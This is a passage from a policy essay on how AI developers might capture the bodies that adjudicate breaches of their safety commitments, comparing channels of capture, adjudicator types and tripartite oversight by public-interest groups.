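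The second criterion matters only if penalties are large. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is small for a frontier developer, although a finding against it could also drive away customers. Without this criterion, favors, information and shared outlook tie for first with 5 points each, and the choice and payment of judges falls to 3 points.

Large penalties can also reduce the number of findings even when developers have no influence over the adjudicator. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) point out in *Responsive Regulation* that juries will not convict rapists if they think the death penalty is too harsh for rape, and that many police officers will not arrest drunk drivers if prison is mandatory. Agencies whose only effective power is to revoke a license have the same problem. A drop in findings after lawmakers raised the penalty would therefore be poor evidence of capture.

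Their solution is an "enforcement pyramid", a series of sanctions that starts with persuasion and a warning letter and rises through fines and prosecution to the loss of a license. A bond that a developer loses all at once has no such steps. If an adjudicator thinks wrongly taking $100 million is nine times as bad as missing a breach, she needs to be 90 percent sure before she finds one. If the first breach costs the developer only $10 million, and she thinks wrongly taking that is a tenth as bad as wrongly taking $100 million, she needs to be only about 47 percent sure.

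The channels also reinforce one another. An adjudicator who cannot interpret the logs has to trust someone else's account of them, so friendships can influence her more. She also has to recruit people who can interpret the logs, many of whom have worked for a developer or would like to. She is easier to frighten because she cannot tell how strong her case is. Better information would weaken all three channels, but removing her friends from the case would not give her that information.

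For a typical adjudicator, dependence on the developer for information is the most serious channel of capture, followed by threats. If the developer chooses or pays the adjudicator, however, that arrangement deserves attention first, because the remedy is known.

### Two studies of capture in AI policy

The two direct studies of capture in AI policy emphasize other channels. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. None of the experts worked for a company developing general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a list of channels and asked which mattered most.

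Agenda-setting, or influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and direct advocacy in 13. Influence through academia came up in 10, control of information in 9, and influence through the media and through social or intellectual status in 7 each. Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured US AI policy.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms in five categories and looked for them in 100 news articles, 25 from their own collection and 75 from Reuters coverage around three AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. They found 249 instances, with at least one in all but 11 articles. The most common categories were influence over public debate and what they call "elusion of law". They coded 17 percent of articles as showing a company disregarding existing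 law and 14 percent as showing one misinterpreting it.

These figures depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from their own collection but only 3 percent of those from Reuters. The coding also required a lot of judgment. Two people coded each article, and before discussing their differences, they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. The study does not measure how much capture occurs or what effect it has.

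Both studies are mainly about how governments make rules, and their results may not carry over to breach cases. A company may get a weaker law by convincing lawmakers that regulation will make the country lose the AI race to China, but that argument is irrelevant to whether OpenAI published the risk tiers it had promised. Advocacy is also more restricted, because a judge, unlike a legislator meeting with lobbyists, normally may not discuss a pending case in private with one side. Control of information ranked only fourth on the experts' list, but it matters much more when the accused company holds the logs. Agenda-setting does have a counterpart in enforcement, because an office has to decide which complaints to pursue.

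The interviews also took place before any authority in the United States, Britain or the EU was enforcing rules for general-purpose AI, which Wei and colleagues think is why the experts said little about enforcement. Wei and colleagues left bribes and private threats out of their discussion because they considered these less relevant in the United States, so the study cannot show that threats are rare. OpenAI subpoenaed critics the following year.

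In their news study, Birhane and colleagues count an article's report that a company broke the law or stretched its meaning as a mechanism of capture. But an adjudicator has to decide whether the company did so, and a developer that breaks its promise has not captured anyone just by breaking it. A count based on news articles will also tend to miss channels that reporters can't see, such as an office quietly dropping a complaint.

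Some of the experts' remarks do apply to breach cases. One recalled that Facebook had allowed racially targeted housing advertisements, and said the technology industry had broken some rules for about ten years because enforcers didn't understand what was happening and didn't have the capacity to act. That supports ranking information first. Another expected the revolving door to speed up once a company's survival could depend on how an agency read one line of law. If that expert is right, the hope of a job should score 2 on the second criterion, which would put it level with threats.

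### How the ranking changes with the adjudicator

| Adjudicator | Greatest danger | Next danger | First safeguard to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected attorney general | Threats, including political ones | Missing information | A published decision on every complaint |
| EU AI Office | Missing information | Political pressure | Technical staff and routine inspection of logs |
| Industry self-regulatory organization | Members' control of votes and money | Threats to resign | Judges whom members cannot appoint or dismiss |
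| Licensed private verifier | Developer's choice and payment | Hope of a future job | Random assignment at a fixed fee |
| Ad hoc panel deciding on a bond | Developer's choice of panelists | Missing information | A random draw that neither side can alter |

Electoral pressure threatens an attorney general more than bribery or commercial dependence does. An attorney general has to win elections and can drop a complaint without explanation, but does not rely on developers for business, and a $1 million penalty gives a developer little reason to risk a bribe.

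The EU's AI Office can impose much larger penalties, so a developer has more reason to withhold evidence and to fight. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes the European Commission, which includes the office, as the sole enforcer of the rules for AI models. The Commission also interprets those rules, and its non-binding guidelines extend "serious incidents" to serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model. If the Commission adopts a narrow reading or loses interest, no other enforcer can step in. Its leaders also have economic goals, and Birhane and colleagues note that its president, Ursula von der Leyen, has called for deregulation.

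The Commission's lack of public findings so far is hard to interpret, because an agency that has strong powers but relies on quiet persuasion looks much like a captured one from outside. *Responsive Regulation* describes a group of Australian agencies that hardly ever used their enormous powers, such as taking over a bank or shutting down a broadcaster. Ayres and Braithwaite call these agencies "benign big guns" and suspect that such powers make quiet persuasion more effective, but their data could not show whether the agencies achieved their goals.

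When an industry body judges breaches, its members can excuse failings they share or gang up on a rival. Paying the judges well would not prevent this if members could still replace them.

Ball proposes to deter lenient verifiers with the threat of losing their licenses. If the government revoked a verifier's license, every developer it had certified would lose its protection from lawsuits, so careful developers would avoid a verifier with a lax reputation. But revocation would also punish clients that had done nothing wrong, and Ball calls it a blunt instrument to be used only for serious misconduct.

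An ad hoc panel breaks up after one case, so friendships have less time to form and the developer can't threaten to block a member's reappointment. But members may still want to sit on the next panel, and they will know which side is likely to choose its members again. The panel also starts with no technical staff and may never have seen the developer's systems.

### Industry, politicians or the rules themselves

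Both studies treat industry influence as the main danger. The argument from motive is strong, because the accused developer loses more from a finding of breach than anyone else. Industry can also use many of the channels without a politician's help.

Others worry more about political control. The legal scholar Gadinis argues that a president could direct almost any federal AI regulator. A politician who can dismiss the adjudicator can stop a case that industry could only delay. Birhane and colleagues cite the advocacy group Public Citizen, which reports that the current US administration has halted, dropped or withdrawn hundreds of enforcement cases over alleged corporate wrongdoing. This record is consistent with either political control or industry influence, because companies may have asked for the leniency.

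Metcalf warns in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) that safety rules are a likely tool of capture, which he defines as powerful organizations using regulations to enrich themselves unjustly. Dickinson cites him as attributing this risk to rapid innovation, companies that know more than their regulators, and concentrated resources. Metcalf's definition fits a large developer that uses a breach finding to ruin a small competitor. It fits less well when a developer escapes a fine it deserved, which is probably the more common danger for an adjudicator.

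Ball also distrusts a central regulator, but for a different reason. He writes that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. He worries more that professions AI might replace, such as lawyers, teachers and health workers, could use a single regulator to slow AI down. They might demand that a licensed human review everything an AI produces in their field. This is a serious objection to an agency that writes rules for all of AI, but a much weaker one to an adjudicator that can only decide whether a developer kept its own promise.

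The experts in 2024 mostly shared Ball's doubt about entrenchment. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and one of them thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when training a model costs billions of dollars. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since begun planning private standards, which makes the question of entrenchment more pressing.

Enough findings would help distinguish the three views, which predict different patterns. Industry influence should lead the adjudicator to miss breaches, mainly by developers with the most money and contacts. Political control should produce findings that favor developers the government likes, go against those it dislikes, and shift after elections. If safety rules mainly entrench large firms, small developers should lose more often than the evidence warrants. That last pattern could rarely appear in California, where the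 duty to follow a safety framework covers only large developers.

### Safeguards that work against each other

An adjudicator needs people who understand frontier models, and those people often have ties to developers. Suppose an expert from industry would recognize 90 of 100 real breaches, while an outsider would recognize and report 70. If loyalty leads the expert to excuse a tenth of the ones she recognizes, she still reports 81. She does worse than the outsider only if she excuses more than about 22 percent. Reiss (2012) argues that whether a close relationship between industry and regulator serves the public is an empirical question. Nobody has measured what share of the breaches they recognize AI evaluators excuse out of loyalty.

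Ball would let private oversight bodies hire from industry within limits. He suggests making staff sell their stakes in developers, capping the share of staff with industry experience and keeping recent industry employees off the board. Staff who know the industry could then explain the evidence to a board with fewer ties to developers. But a cap might leave the body short of technical staff in its early years, when most qualified people have worked for a developer.

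Outsiders need an adjudicator's published reasons to judge whether it examined the right evidence, but a full account of how a model escaped its test environment could help attackers. The adjudicator can publish its reasoning and withhold the technical details, as long as the developer does not decide what to withhold. OpenAI had that power in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

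Signed decisions let researchers check whether adjudicators who later join a developer had favored it, but they also let the developer see whom to reward or punish. An office could instead leave decisions unsigned and give researchers records that identify each adjudicator by a code number. With only three or four adjudicators, though, a developer could probably guess who wrote each decision.

On-site access conflicts with rotation because people confide in inspectors they trust. *Responsive Regulation* describes safety directors at coal mines who took an inspector aside, pointed out a hazard that head office would not pay to fix, and asked the inspector to insist on repairs. In American and Australian nursing homes, inspection teams almost always got a useful tip from the staff. Inspectors who behaved like tough enforcers from the start learned little. An AI evaluator who is replaced every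 year may never hear about problems that engineers would mention to someone they knew well.

In *Tripartism* (1991), Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the conditions that encourage cooperation between a firm and its regulator often encourage capture and corruption as well. The standard remedies are to rotate staff, limit their discretion and have one agency oversee several industries, but these also make cooperation harder. Ayres and Braithwaite instead propose letting the regulator and the firm stay close while a third party watches both.

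### A third party with full standing

Ayres and Braithwaite propose giving a public-interest group the same information as the regulator, a seat in its negotiations with the firm, and the same right to take the firm to court.

Game theory can show when friendliness does harm. The firm can comply in good faith or cheat, and the regulator can be lenient or punitive. In an example with invented payoffs, each side gets 3 if the firm complies and the regulator is lenient. If the regulator punishes a firm that complies, the regulator gets 4 and the firm gets 0. If the regulator is lenient toward a firm that cheats, the regulator gets 0 and the firm gets 4. If it punishes a firm that cheats, each side gets 2.

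A captured regulator puts some weight, α, on the firm's payoff and the rest on its own. Its gain from being punitive is then

- against a firm that complies: (1 − α) × (4 − 3) + α × (0 − 3) = 1 − 4α
- against a firm that cheats: (1 − α) × (2 − 0) + α × (2 − 4) = 2 − 4α.

If α, the degree of capture, is below 25 percent, the regulator gains by punishing even a firm that complies. Between 25 and 50 percent, it punishes only a firm that cheats. Above 50 percent, it punishes neither. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore conclude that some capture is desirable. With other payoffs, the middle range can disappear.

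The conclusion applies better to penalties than to findings. An adjudicator can reasonably go easy on a developer that reported its own lapse and fixed it, but should not declare that the lapse never happened. The public-interest group would be most useful when α is above 50 percent, because it could sue a cheating firm that the regulator forgave. Ayres and Braithwaite describe their case as purely theoretical and ask others to find out where it holds.

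In AI, the obvious candidates are watchdogs such as the Midas Project and Encode, which already read safety frameworks closely and challenge developers over them. But the Midas Project is small and has struggled to get insurance. METR has the technical skill to examine logs but has relied on developers for access. Trade unions and consumer organizations have members and money of their own but would have to hire experts. A watchdog with the right to sue could hire METR, much as a plaintiff hires an expert witness.

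Companies that lose money when AI goes wrong could also do the job. *Tripartism* notes that insurers and gas utilities have pushed for tough product safety standards in the United States. Cyber insurers, banks and platforms such as Hugging Face have a similar interest in AI that does not break into other companies' systems. They would probably care less about a skipped test that had not yet cost them anything.

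Money would be a problem for most of these groups. Several US laws let private parties sue on the government's behalf and, if they win, keep a share of what it recovers. The revival of one of these laws in the 1980s led to a surge of suits, mostly against defense contractors. But in California, a quarter of the maximum penalty would be only $250,000, so a group would need public funding or a share of a much larger penalty.

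Developers could capture the group through many of the same channels they could use to capture the adjudicator. Its staff may want jobs at developers and may share friends with their safety teams. A developer could overwhelm it with documents or subpoenas. A rival could fund it, giving it a reason to pursue one company and spare another. The R Street Institute casts AI safety advocates as the sincere "Baptists" in Yandle's story. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of Ayres and Braithwaite, argues that they do not take the subtle influence of interest groups seriously enough, so their proposals are unlikely to make regulation serve the public better.

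Their main defense is to make the group's position contestable, so that others can replace a group that becomes too lenient. They give the example of an Australian consumer federation that had the resources to sit on only about 50 standards committees at a time. It sometimes declined a seat but asked for drafts and minutes, so it could still step in if a committee went wrong. An AI watchdog could likewise receive notice of every complaint and decision while pursuing only a few.

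Someone would still have to choose the group, and if the adjudicator did, it could pick a friendly one. *Tripartism* discusses two alternatives. Political parties could name the groups they would empower in their election platforms, or every citizen could receive a voucher to give to a group of their choice. Vouchers would also give groups money that no donor could withdraw, but developers could campaign to influence which groups receive them. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried that AI companies would copy Uber and send political appeals directly to their users.

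A government could instead employ its own public advocate. The Tobin Project's conclusion to *Preventing Regulatory Capture* lists consumer empowerment programs tied to regulators among the defenses against capture. An advocate on a public salary would not need donors, but the politicians who paid that salary could cut it. If a few outside groups could also sue, the advocate's silence would do less harm.
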